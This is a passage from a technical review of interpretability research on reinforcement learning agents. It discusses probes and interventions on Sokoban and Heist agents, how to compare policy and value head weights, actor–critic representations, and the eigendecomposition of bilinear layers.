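The remaining 22% of moves are harder to interpret. The dense head could be using information outside the pooled channels, or correcting for squares where the pooled signal is weak. The replacement could also be too crude, since it has to weight every square equally and has no ReLU units. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the dense head does anything sophisticated.

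Linear probes on all the channels predicted the next action about as well as single channels did, and features from sparse autoencoders did worse, by 5.9 points of F1 on average. The network's own channels are therefore good units for describing the next move, at least in this layer.

### Other Sokoban networks

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for these channels in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method labelled a channel if its activations predicted the relevant moves well enough. It found three or four grid-next-action channels and three or four pooled ones in each network. The method may have overlooked the missing channels, since it also missed one of the four grid channels in the original network. The four networks also had similar kernels for extending paths. The researchers did not repeat the edits to the next-action channels,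 so the replication shows that the channels form reliably but doesn't establish that each network's dense layer depends on them.

A separately trained DRC(3,3) agent gives further evidence for the plan, but less for the next-action channels. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read planned agent and box moves at each square. They then used the probes' weights to steer the agent towards a longer route in 200 handcrafted levels. The agent took the longer route and solved the level in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. When they steered it towards longer box routes in another 200 levels, the range was 56.2% to 80.6%. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies the same kind of probe for agent moves to other recurrent Sokoban networks in an appendix.

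However, when Bush and colleagues tried to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead from a whole layer at once, their probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw picture. If this agent had pooled channels like the other one, the action one step ahead should have been easy to predict. The probes took the layers' internal memory as input rather than the output that goes to the dense layer, which may explain the difference. The agent's dense layer also receives the encoded picture directly, so it has another way to locate the agent and may not need the same pooled signal.

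The maze agent's IMPALA network has no step that sends each channel's maximum to every square. Its convolutions would have to spread a signal from one position to the next, so there is less reason to expect pooled channels in this network.

### The value output

The pooled channels cannot explain the value estimate, because the next move may be "down" whether the agent is ten moves from finishing or thirty. If one box is left and the agent follows its plan exactly, then with the training discount of 0.97 per move, the value should be about 7.5 with ten moves remaining and about 2.6 with thirty. The dense layer needs some measure of the remaining work, which the four direction signals don't provide.

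Taufeeque and colleagues conjecture that the network "likely counts" the active squares in the path channels, based on probes from the 2024 paper that predicted the value head's output. Probes on all of a layer's activations explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer, and probes on each channel's average over the grid explained 95.2% to 99.5%. Probes on single squares explained only 41.0% to 79.2%. An average over the grid is enough to count active squares, so these results fit the conjecture well. They would also fit if the network used another quantity that changes with the number of remaining moves, such as the number of unsolved boxes.

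The probes' inputs also included each layer's internal memory, which the dense layer does not receive. The probe results don't show which of the 256 dense units use the information. One channel in the last layer seems to track the value or the elapsed time at a single square, but the researchers marked its function as unclear.

The "value function" in the full title of *Interpreting learned search* refers to the strength of the path channels' activations, which determines which of several competing routes survives, rather than to the value head's estimate. According to the paper, these activations do not capture plan length at all. The value head's estimate has to reflect length, because each extra move incurs a 0.1 penalty and delays the final reward, so it can't simply be a copy of the activation strength.

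## The Heist agent: probing each dense layer

Research on the Sokoban agent traced the next move as far as the input to the dense layers. A researcher studying an agent that plays Heist went further and trained linear probes on all three dense layers. The probes seem to show that the network discards information about its goal as it computes a direction, but some of the probe scores are hard to reconcile with how well the agent plays.

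The work comes from a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock and summarised online in 2026. The author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding platform Manifund describes a master's degree with Shock on interpreting reinforcement learning models.

Heist levels contain up to three keys, always needed in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a lock of its own colour, and the level ends when the agent reaches a gem. The agent uses the small design with five convolutional layers that Hilton and colleagues introduced for CoinRun in *Understanding RL vision*. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, because it did not learn the game from a fixed set. Its average reward reached 9.99 out of 10.

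The agent follows the usual order even when it doesn't need to. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, it could have walked straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

### Two sets of probe scores

One set of probes predicted the agent's current target, which is one of the three keys or the gem. The other predicted a direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing among four equally common answers would score 25%:

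| Probe | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

In the paper's interpretation, the convolutions identify the target and the first two dense layers turn it into movement, so the target becomes harder to read as the direction becomes easier. Both scores drop sharply at fc3, which the paper attributes to the network compressing everything into action probabilities and a value.

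The target scores fit this account better than the direction scores. Direction accuracy at fc2 is only 3.7 points higher than at conv3a, which is two layers before the first dense layer. If each probe had been tested on 1,000 independent frames, the standard error of that difference would be about 2 points, and it would be larger because frames from the same level are not independent. The larger rise, from 51.7% at conv4a to 62.9% at fc1, mostly makes up for a fall between conv3a and conv4a. So the direction was about as easy to read at conv3a as in the dense layers.

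The probes may also score highly on the target in the convolutions simply by detecting which keys are visible. The agent collects the keys in a fixed order, so the keys still in the maze usually reveal the target. For example, the target is blue while the blue key is there, and green once the blue key is gone and the green key remains. A probe could therefore score close to 100% even if the layer contained nothing about which key the agent was pursuing. The fall from 97.6% to 76.8% might then show the dense layers losing visual detail rather than using up information about a goal.

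The cross-shaped maze could distinguish between these explanations because all three keys are present and the agent occasionally goes for something other than the blue key. If the probe detects the agent's goal, its prediction should change then, but if it only detects visible keys, it should keep predicting "blue".

### The puzzle at fc3

The CoinRun network has two hidden dense layers followed by the output layer, so fc3 is very likely the output layer here, as the author's explanation implies. The action logits are the one place where the agent's direction of movement has to be present, so a score of 21.1% there needs an explanation, which depends on what the "direction" label means.

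Suppose it means the agent's own most likely move. If each direction had a single logit, a probe could pick the largest and be right every time. Procgen agents often have several outputs for the same direction, which makes the comparison harder, but accuracy would still be above chance.

The label could instead mean the next step on the correct path. Judging by its average reward, the agent finishes nearly every level, so it must take that step fairly often. It may still wander, because a detour doesn't reduce its reward as long as it finishes in time. The label could also mean the straight-line direction from the agent to its target, ignoring walls. Walls would then often force the agent to move another way, which could explain why no layer scores above 67.3%. But the agent should still move right more often when the target is on the right, and the logits should reflect this.

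None of these meanings readily explains the score of 21.1%. With four labels, a probe that ignored its input and always gave the most common label would score at least 25%, provided the test frames had the same mix of labels as the training frames. A fifth label, such as "no movement", would lower this minimum to 20%. If there was no fifth label, a small test set or a problem with fitting the probe seems more likely than the outputs containing no information about direction.

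The 20.4% score for the target raises a similar doubt. If fc3 includes the value estimate, it should contain at least some information about the target, because an agent looking for its first key usually has longer to go than one heading for the gem.

### What a linear probe can gain from a later layer

In the bilinear maze agent, a probe scored higher on the logits than on the dense layer that feeds them, although the logits can't contain anything that layer lacks. The same limit applies to fc2 and fc3, and a short derivation shows how far it extends. Let h be the fc2 activations after their ReLU, and let the output layer compute

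z = Wh + b

A linear probe on the outputs calculates one score per label, Uz + v, and chooses the label with the highest score. Substituting for z gives

Uz + v = (UW)h + (Ub + v)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on h, with weights UW and biases Ub + v, and its output matches the original probe's on every frame. In the same way, if layer B is a linear function of layer A, any linear probe on B can be rewritten as a linear probe on A. So if a trained probe on B scores higher than one on A, a better probe on A exists, and the difference comes from how the probes were trained.

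This puts the 67.3% at fc2 in doubt as well. If the largest logit matched the direction label in 90% of frames, a probe on fc2 could score 90% by copying the policy head's weights. So either the agent's preferred move often differs from the label, or the probe on fc2 missed much of what a linear probe could find.

A probe can miss readable information because it has too many weights to fit. If the Heist layers are the same size as those in the CoinRun network, conv3a has 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 activations and fc2 has 512, so a probe with four labels needs 32,768 weights for conv3a and 2,048 for fc2. With fewer training frames than activations, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, so it may learn patterns that don't hold on new frames. This alone could explain why fc2 scores 3.7 points higher than conv3a.

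Training both probes on increasing numbers of frames would help settle this. If the conv3a score kept rising while the fc2 score levelled off, we could learn little about the network from the gap. Shuffling the labels would be a second check, because if a probe still beat guessing on new frames, the test would be flawed.

### When a ReLU makes a real difference

The argument does not extend to layers with a ReLU between them. A ReLU can make a fact linearly readable that was not so before. As an invented example, suppose one activation is 1 when the target is to the right and 0 when it is to the left. Another is 1 when a wall blocks the direct way, so that the agent has to set off in the opposite direction. Call them r and w, and suppose a dense layer computes ReLU(r + w) and ReLU(r + w − 1):

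| r | w | Go right? | ReLU(r + w) | ReLU(r + w − 1) | First minus twice second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After the ReLUs, a weighted sum gives the right answer in all four rows. No weighted sum of r and w alone can do this. It would need a bias of zero or less to give "no" in the first row, and each weight would need to exceed the size of that bias to give "yes" in the next two. The two weights together would then also exceed it, wrongly giving "yes" in the last row.

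A rise in direction accuracy across the dense layers could therefore reflect real computation of this kind. The second layer would still contain no new information, since r and w already determine the answer and a nonlinear probe could have found it in them. The ReLUs put the answer in a form that the linear policy head can use.

One could look for such computation in the Heist agent by training small nonlinear probes alongside the linear ones. If a nonlinear probe decoded the direction well at conv4a and a linear one did not, while both succeeded at fc2, that would support the author's second stage. But the nonlinear probe might do the computation itself, so its success at conv4a would show only that the layer contained the information needed to compute the direction.

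### Readable information that the outputs ignore

Even a perfectly fitted probe would not show whether the agent uses the information the probe reads. At fc2, much of that information may have no effect on the outputs. Changing the activations by δ changes the outputs by Wδ, where W is the output weight matrix. If the agent has 15 action outputs, like the maze agent, and one value output, W has 16 rows. With 512 activations, there are at least 496 independent directions of change that leave every output unchanged.

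If two units have identical weights to all the outputs, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the outputs unchanged, but a probe can still read the difference between the units. The probe read the current target with 76.8% accuracy at fc2, but that information could be stored entirely in differences like this, left over from earlier layers, or it could affect only the value estimate.

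The output weights would allow an exact check of whether the target information in fc2 directly affects the agent's moves. One could split the target probe's directions into a part that changes the outputs and a part that does not, remove each separately from the fc2 activations, and measure the probe's accuracy again. If accuracy fell only after removing the part that does not change the outputs, the target information the probe reads would have no direct effect on the moves. The Heist probes on the dense layers have not been followed by interventions, unlike those of Bush and colleagues in Sokoban, who intervened after probing and showed that the plans they had read could change the agent's actions.

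### Interventions that end at the convolutions

The study did test causal effects in the convolutional layers. In the cross-shaped maze, adding 4.8 to every activation in conv4a made the agent take the green key first instead of the blue one 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of runs. In conv2a, an offset of only 0.3 was enough to change the agent's choice, and a positive offset sent it to the red key in up to 75% of runs. The sign of the offset therefore has no consistent effect across layers, and the author found it hard to predict which offset would lead to which object.

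The conv4a result suggests a simple experiment on the first dense layer, fc1. One could measure how much adding 4.8 to every conv4a activation changes the input to each of fc1's 256 units on average, then add that change to the unit's bias instead. If conv4a fed directly into fc1, the two edits would be equivalent, because each unit's input would change by 4.8 times the sum of its weights in every frame. In the CoinRun design they are only approximately equivalent, because a ReLU and a pooling step come between the two layers. If the agent still switched to the green key with only the biases changed, a fixed shift in the first dense layer would be enough to change its target.

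To explain the offsets, the author proposes that negative activations mark the areas the agent still has to visit. In one conv4a channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. If so, adding a positive offset would imitate a later stage of the game. Setting activations to zero over chosen regions kept the agent out of them in every test, which fits this idea. Changing just 13 of the 32 channels was enough, wherever the objects were.

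It is less clear what the dense layers receive from these negative activations. Negative values can only appear before a ReLU, and in the CoinRun network a ReLU follows every convolution. If the Heist network does the same, −12.6 and −0.8 both become zero before they reach fc1. In that case, setting a negative activation to zero would not affect later layers, so the agent must have been reacting to the loss of positive activations in those regions. The negative areas could still be a useful sign of what the network is doing, even though the dense layers would not receive their values directly.

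The author trained sparse autoencoders only on conv3a and conv4a. Their features followed the same pattern as the original channels, with one feature serving several targets at different strengths. The evidence about the dense layers fc1, fc2 and fc3 therefore consists only of probe scores, mostly from a single checkpoint of one agent.

The study argues that edits work in the convolutions because they change the goal before the network translates it into directions, and that edits in later layers would disrupt movement. Activation patching could test this with mazes the study already used. In one experiment, the maze and the agent's position stayed fixed and only the object at the end of a corridor changed. Two such frames have different targets but call for the same move. If fc2 mainly holds directions, copying its activations from one frame to the other should leave the policy almost unchanged.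 Copying them between frames with the same target in different arms of the cross should make the agent turn towards the other arm. Running both tests at fc1 as well would show whether the network translates target into direction between the two layers or before fc1.

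## Comparing the policy and value heads on a shared layer

The Heist probes do not show whether the target information in the last hidden layer affects the agent's moves or only its value estimate. Comparing the weights of the two heads can partly answer this, because each head is a single linear layer on the same activations. But the comparison is easy to get wrong, because the softmax cancels any component that all the actions' weights share.

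### The algebra of two heads

Let h be the activations of the last shared layer. The heads compute

z = Wh + b  and  v = w·h + c

where W has one row of weights for each action and w is the single row for the value. Write Wᵢ for the row of action i. Dividing one softmax probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (Wᵢ − Wⱼ)·h + bᵢ − bⱼ

The policy depends only on differences between action rows, so adding the same vector to every action row doesn't change it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked this numerically on a random layer with 32 activations and ten outputs. Across 100 rewritten versions of the weights, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Adding a vector to the value row w, however, can change the value.

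Here is an invented layer with three units and two actions. The last two columns are centred, which means that the average of the action weights has been subtracted from each:

| Unit | Left | Right | Value | Left, centred | Right, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If all three activations are 1 and the biases are zero, the logits are 2 for left and 6 for right, and the value is 3. Setting A to zero lowers the value to 1 but leaves the gap between the logits at 4, so the policy stays the same. Setting B to zero halves the gap, which changes the policy, but leaves the value at 3. Setting C to zero halves the gap and also lowers the value to 2.

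After centring, the dot products of the value row with the left and right rows are −1 and 1, the cosines are −0.32 and 0.32, and all of the overlap comes from C. With the raw weights, the dot products are 6 and 8, and the cosines, which correct for the lengths of the rows, are 0.85 and 0.96. These high cosines could lead a researcher to conclude that both actions depend on nearly the same features as the value, but most of the raw overlap comes from A, which has no influence on the choice.

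The centred policy rows sum to zero, so their dot products with the value row also sum to zero. If the dot product is positive for some actions, it must be negative for others.

Even after centring, the cosine depends on the scale of each unit's activations. If C's activations were ten times smaller and its outgoing weights ten times larger, the outputs would be the same in every frame, but the cosine between the centred right row and the value row would rise from 0.32 to 0.98. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its unit's activation over many frames removes this dependence. It also excludes from the comparison any unit whose activation never changes, since such a unit can only act as a bias.

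### The Minetest agent

In July 2023, Curtis Huebner and four colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared the policy and value heads of an agent that plays Minetest, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft. They had trained the agent with PPO to break wood. The task was too hard to learn unaided, so they kept the digging action switched on, limited the agent to a few movements, and added rewards for jumping, for having a tree in view and for being near one. The network takes several recent low-resolution greyscale frames as input, and three convolutional layers feed the two heads.

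The researchers reported that the dot products between the weight vectors of the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value estimate) were larger than random. They took this to mean that both heads use the same features. They give no numbers for this comparison in their post and don't mention centring.

If the dot products were mostly positive, their average must have come from the average action row, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. If some were large and positive and others large and negative, part of the overlap would survive centring. An overlap can also be larger than random and still be small. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions have cosines of about 0.03, positive or negative, so a cosine of 0.1 would be well above chance even though the two rows would share only 1% of their squared length.

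Training can also align the two heads without giving them a common feature. For one frame, the gradient of the squared value error with respect to w is 2(v − R)h, where R is the return, as *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) notes in a study of language models. The gradient for each action row is also a multiple of h, gᵢh. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so different frames tend to share a positive average pattern, and updates can shift the rows of both heads along it. To the extent that this pattern is the same in every frame, the shift only adds a constant to each output.

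With plain gradient descent, this drift would not affect the average action row, which would keep its random starting value. Raising all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the policy's objective, so the gᵢ sum to zero and the updates cancel in the average. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves the corresponding conservation law for the last layer of a classifier, and *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives the symmetry behind it. But many PPO agents train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its usual gradient size. Updates of 2, −1 and −1 could become 1, −1 and −1, which no longer cancel. The average action row can then drift along the same pattern as the value row, which would raise the raw dot products without affecting the choice of action.

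Dot products can also miss a feature that both heads use. Suppose one channel detects trees and has only two positions, left and right. The agent earns reward for having a tree in view, so the value head gives both positions a weight of 1. To turn the agent towards the tree, the policy head's preference for turning right over left has a weight of −1 at the left position and 1 at the right. The dot product of (1, 1) and (−1, 1) is zero, although both heads depend entirely on the tree channel.

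Other results on the Minetest agent give better evidence about the policy. The researchers measured the agent's preference for turning right over left, which needs no centring because it is a comparison between actions. The preference reversed when they mirrored the image. It still followed the trees at night, when trees are brighter than their surroundings, so the agent wasn't simply turning towards the darker side. A neuron in the third convolutional layer acted as a tree detector, and its gradient on the turning preference was strong and had the expected sign. Computing the same neuron's gradient on the value would test the claim about shared features more directly than the dot products do.

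### What the actor and critic keep when separated

Giving each head its own network is another way to find out what it needs. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Procgen, with the two heads on either shared or separate networks, and compared the activations that feed the heads. In the IMPALA design they used, these activations are very likely the outputs of the hidden dense layer. Each agent trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels per game.

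The researchers used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The mutual information between X and Y is zero when they are independent. If the activations always revealed which of two equally likely levels the agent was in, their mutual information with level identity would be log 2, or one bit. The true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers estimated mutual information from the distances between each sample and its three nearest neighbours. For example, the estimate for level identity is high when frames from the same level have similar activations. The researchers used 4,096 time steps from each trained agent, drawn from a batch of 65,536.

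The table shows how PPO's separate representations differed from its shared one:

| What the activations reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain this pattern with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one by one and accepts or rejects each, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. To act correctly, the agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective. This doesn't help predict whether the next part is defective, so an ideal actor's successive states are unrelated. The value depends on how many parts remain, which differs between levels and changes predictably from step to step. An ideal critic therefore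 keeps information about the level and time, but could discard whether the current part is defective.

From this, the researchers argue that a shared representation generally can't be optimal for both heads, but their definition of "optimal" requires the smallest possible set of states. A layer with enough units can represent the defect in some and the number of remaining parts in others. Both heads can then work perfectly, though neither has a minimal input. Sharing becomes a problem only when the layer has too few units or when training one head interferes with the other.

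In practice, separation did help PPO: the separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. But sharing everything up to the heads can also work well. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization*, a 2026 study of two-player games, compared designs on 9 × 9 Go. Agents with one output head for both the policy and action values scored 1 to 3%, while agents with separate heads on a shared network scored 53 to 89%. The researchers preferred the shared network to two full networks because it needed less computation.

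### More information in the frames or in the layer

The 37% rise in the actor's information about returns is surprising, because a separate actor has no value head to train it. It could have learned to extract more of this information, or it could have visited situations where the frames themselves revealed more about future reward. To distinguish between these, Garcin and colleagues divided the information in the activations by the information in the frames. The table gives the resulting shares for PPO:

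| Representation | Return | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 89.3% | 65.2% | – |
| Separate actor | 90.1% | 52.3% | 99.9% |
| Separate critic | 93.7% | 88.4% | 85.6% |

The frames contained more return information, but the separate actor had not become better at extracting it, since the share it extracted was almost the same as in the shared network. After separation, the critic still influences the actor through the advantages that train the policy. The researchers conclude that the critic steers the agent towards experience that helps with the critic's predictions, and that this usually makes the agent play worse.

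By contrast, the fall in level information from 65.2% to 52.3% is a change in what the layer keeps. This matters for unseen levels because the researchers prove that the gap between average return on the training levels and on all levels is at most √(2D²·I/|L|), where I is the mutual information between the actor's representation and the level, |L| is the number of training levels and D is twice the largest possible value. With 200 levels, values of at most 10 and I = 2, the gap can't exceed about 2.8. If I fell to 1, the limit would be 2. A lower limit rules out the largest gaps but doesn't guarantee that the actual gap shrinks.

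The percentages are estimates, and the researchers capped them at 100% because the method sometimes underestimates the information in the frames. The shared network trained three times on each batch of play, the separate actor once and the separate critic nine times, so some of the difference in level information may come from repeated training on the same data. The researchers also tested phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that adds phases of training in which the actor's network learns to predict the value. They found that the extra updates were the main cause of the higher level information in PPG's actor, which is a reason to suspect that repeated training had an effect here too. PPG's actor kept 75.5% of the level information when separate and 70.0% when shared, so separating the networks does not always make the actor forget the level.

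### Reading a shared dense layer

These results suggest that if a unit in a shared layer recognises individual levels or tracks progress through an episode, it may mostly serve the value head. This might explain some of the unreadable features in the CoinRun agent trained on only 100 levels, whose value estimate rose as if it had memorised the remaining steps. A shared representation may also become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy when the critic's loss dominates training, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

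In a separate policy network, every unit can affect only the policy, so there is no doubt about which head it serves. A probe would still find value information there, because situations that call for different actions often have different expected returns too. The same is true in language models. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a method that estimates value with a small readout from the policy's internal states. The method scored higher overall than PPO with a separate, full-sized critic on both models tested.

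Training a separate policy network also produces a different agent with different experience, so it can't explain an existing shared layer. For that layer, one can instead split the value row w into its projection onto the span of the centred action rows and a remainder. The CoinRun agent has nine actions, so this span covers at most eight of the 512 dimensions in its last hidden layer. Moving the layer's activations along the remainder changes the value without changing any action probability.

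In the three-unit example, the centred rows span the direction (0, 1, 1). The value row (2, 0, 1) projects onto this direction as (0, ½, ½), leaving a remainder of (2, −½, ½). Adding this remainder to the activations raises the value by 4.5 and doesn't change the gap between right and left. The remainder has 90% of the value row's squared length. For a random value row in the CoinRun agent, this share would be about 98% on average. A much lower share, after rescaling the units by their standard deviations, would be evidence that the two heads use common directions.

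The same split helps with ablation. Removing a direction that affects only the value can't change how a trained agent plays, because the agent chooses actions using only the policy head. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly divides the three active neurons of a Pong agent into those that distinguish between actions and those that encode value. In earlier layers the split is only approximate, since a change there passes through more ReLUs before reaching the heads.

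### Saliency and probes for each head

Poupart (2025) uses TDHook, a software library for interpreting models with several inputs or outputs, to demonstrate two other ways to compare the outputs. The first demonstration uses maia-1900, a chess network with six shared blocks, a policy head, and a second head that gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Like the other Maia networks, it learned to predict human moves rather than to maximise reward.

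Poupart computed saliency maps, which show how sensitive an output is to each part of the input, for a position where Black can force checkmate in two moves. Black's rook gives check, the white king steps aside, and the rook mates with the bishop's protection. For the logit of the best move, the rook and bishop had positive saliency and the white king had negative saliency. For the probability of winning, the attacking pieces again had high positive saliency, as did the white queen, which a black knight could capture. Black's king and a pawn had negative saliency, which Poupart attributes to their being weak points.

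The difference is plausible, since capturing the queen would improve Black's chances but isn't part of the mating sequence. But the policy map explains a single logit, so a piece that raised the logits of all legal moves equally would appear on it without affecting the choice, just as unit A did. Subtracting the average saliency over all legal moves would correct this. Attributions like those for the CoinRun agent's value estimate would need the same correction if applied to a logit. The chess maps also cover only one position, and because they cover the whole network, they don't show where in the shared blocks the two outputs begin to rely on different information. Poupart describes the maps' predictive power as limited.

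The second demonstration uses separate policy and value networks, trained with PPO to balance an inverted double pendulum. Each has six hidden dense layers of 32 units with tanh activations. Poupart fitted a linear probe to every layer of both networks to predict the agent's action, and scored it by R², the share of the variation in the action that the probe explains on new data. The policy network's layers generally predicted the action better than the value network's. But many of the value network's layers predicted it better than the raw observations did, even though that network isn't used to choose the action.

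The value network computes only functions of the pendulum's state, and the action depends on the same state, so some of these functions happen to help predict the action. In a shared layer, units that only the value head uses could also help predict the action.

The scores fell in the last layers of the policy network. Poupart attributes this to compression and to the randomness of sampled actions. Randomness alone can't explain the fall, because it would limit the score equally at every layer. If the network computes its average action as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, that layer should be one of the easiest to probe. Predicting the average action instead of the sampled one would show whether the fall is real.

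In the value network's last layers, the probe overfitted, fitting its training examples but failing on new ones. These layers may have lost information about the action while keeping the value, as expected if they serve only the critic. But a linear probe on 32 activations has only 33 parameters, so overfitting also suggests that training examples were few or the activations nearly redundant.

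## Bilinear agents: decomposing dense-layer weights exactly

The policy and value heads are linear, so researchers can compare their weights exactly. In the layer below, ReLUs switch units on and off, so an input's effect on an action changes from frame to frame. One way to avoid this is to train an agent without ReLUs. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums together, because they are easier to analyse mathematically. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed a way to split such a layer into ranked input patterns, and Oozeer and colleagues applied it to a maze agent. For each action, one fixed matrix describes how that agent's dense layer affects the action's score in every frame.

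### Replacing the ReLU with a product

An ordinary dense layer with input x computes ReLU(Wx). A bilinear layer has a second weight matrix, V, and computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element. Unit a therefore outputs (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), where wₐ and vₐ are its rows in the two matrices. If its two weighted sums are 3 and 2, it outputs 6. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over pairs of inputs, in which the product xᵢxⱼ has the weight wₐᵢvₐⱼ.

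The policy head then adds up the units. If u is the list of one action's weights, that action's logit, apart from its bias, is

Σₐ uₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx, with Q = Σₐ uₐwₐvₐᵀ

The entry Qᵢⱼ is the weight of the product xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, replacing Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ with their average doesn't change the logit, so we can assume that Q is symmetric. A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each has an eigenvalue λₖ, and together they give

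xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ(eₖ·x)²

Each eigenvector is a pattern over the inputs. To find how much it adds to the logit, square the pattern's strength in x and multiply by the eigenvalue. Because the strength is squared, an input that matches the pattern and its exact opposite have the same effect. A pattern with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the logit, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. The patterns don't interact, so a researcher can rank them by the size of their eigenvalues and study them one at a time.

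*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes ReLU networks as dividing the input space into regions, each with its own linear map. A bilinear layer instead has the same Q for every input. The logit's sensitivity to xᵢ is twice the i-th entry of Qx, so the effect of xᵢ still depends on the other entries of x, but Q gives this dependence for all frames.

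A layer that computes only products of inputs can't pass a signal on unchanged. Adding biases solves this, and the algebra stays the same if we append a constant 1 to x. The product of an input and this constant is the input itself.

### Two eigenvalues for a unit, many for an action

The simplest bilinear unit multiplies two inputs, and its output is a difference of two squares:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

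Here Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two entries. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2. If both inputs are 1, the two squares contribute 1 and 0. If only one input is 1, they contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel. So for inputs of 0 or 1, the unit is active only when both are 1, but neither eigenvector detects this by itself.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar pair of eigenvalues in a small language model. One feature became active when a negation such as "not" coincided with a signal for negative words, and it made positive words more likely. Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. Without the negation, the contributions of the two corresponding eigenvectors roughly cancelled. An approximation using only these eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

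The same identity covers any bilinear unit, whatever the number of inputs:

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

Two squares are enough, so the unit's matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. (To get the eigenvectors themselves, one first rescales w and v to the same length, multiplying one and dividing the other by the same number. This leaves the product unchanged and makes w + v and w − v perpendicular.)

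An action's logit combines all the units, and each unit can add two squares, so a layer with 256 units and at least 512 inputs can give an action up to 512 nonzero eigenvalues. The squares from different units generally overlap, and the eigendecomposition combines them into a new set of perpendicular patterns. Because these patterns are computed from the whole layer, they can be meaningful even if every unit mixes several functions.

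The method needs a meaningful output direction to start from. For the last hidden layer of a policy network, the actions provide one. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find output directions inside deeper models, which makes the analysis depend on data again.

### What the method finds in images of digits

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits with a single bilinear layer. They decomposed the layer once for each digit and projected the eigenvectors back onto the image. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues were patterns for the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two were patterns for the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Separately trained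 classifiers of the same size had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

In another test, the researchers already knew the rule the network had learned. The correct answer was "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark reversed. The researchers decomposed the "true" weights minus the "false" weights, since only this difference affects the softmax. This gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the picture. A square suits this rule because it has the same value for a pattern and its opposite.

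These classifiers are easy to interpret because a linear map connects the pixels to the bilinear layer, so a person can view each eigenvector as a picture. In an agent, the dense layer receives channels from the last convolution, and reading an eigenvector requires knowing what those channels represent. Eigenvectors also depend on how the model is trained. When the digit classifiers were trained without random noise added to the images, their eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edges, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting.

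### A maze agent without ReLUs

Oozeer and colleagues started from a simplified IMPALA network with only one convolution in each residual block. They trained one version with ReLUs and another with bilinear convolutions and a bilinear dense layer, using PPO on the easy levels of four Procgen games: Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball. The bilinear agents matched and sometimes exceeded the ReLU agents' rewards, and generally learned faster. At the same width, a bilinear layer has twice as many weights, which might account for some of this. The bilinear agents also had more unexplained variance, which probably means that their value head predicted returns less well.

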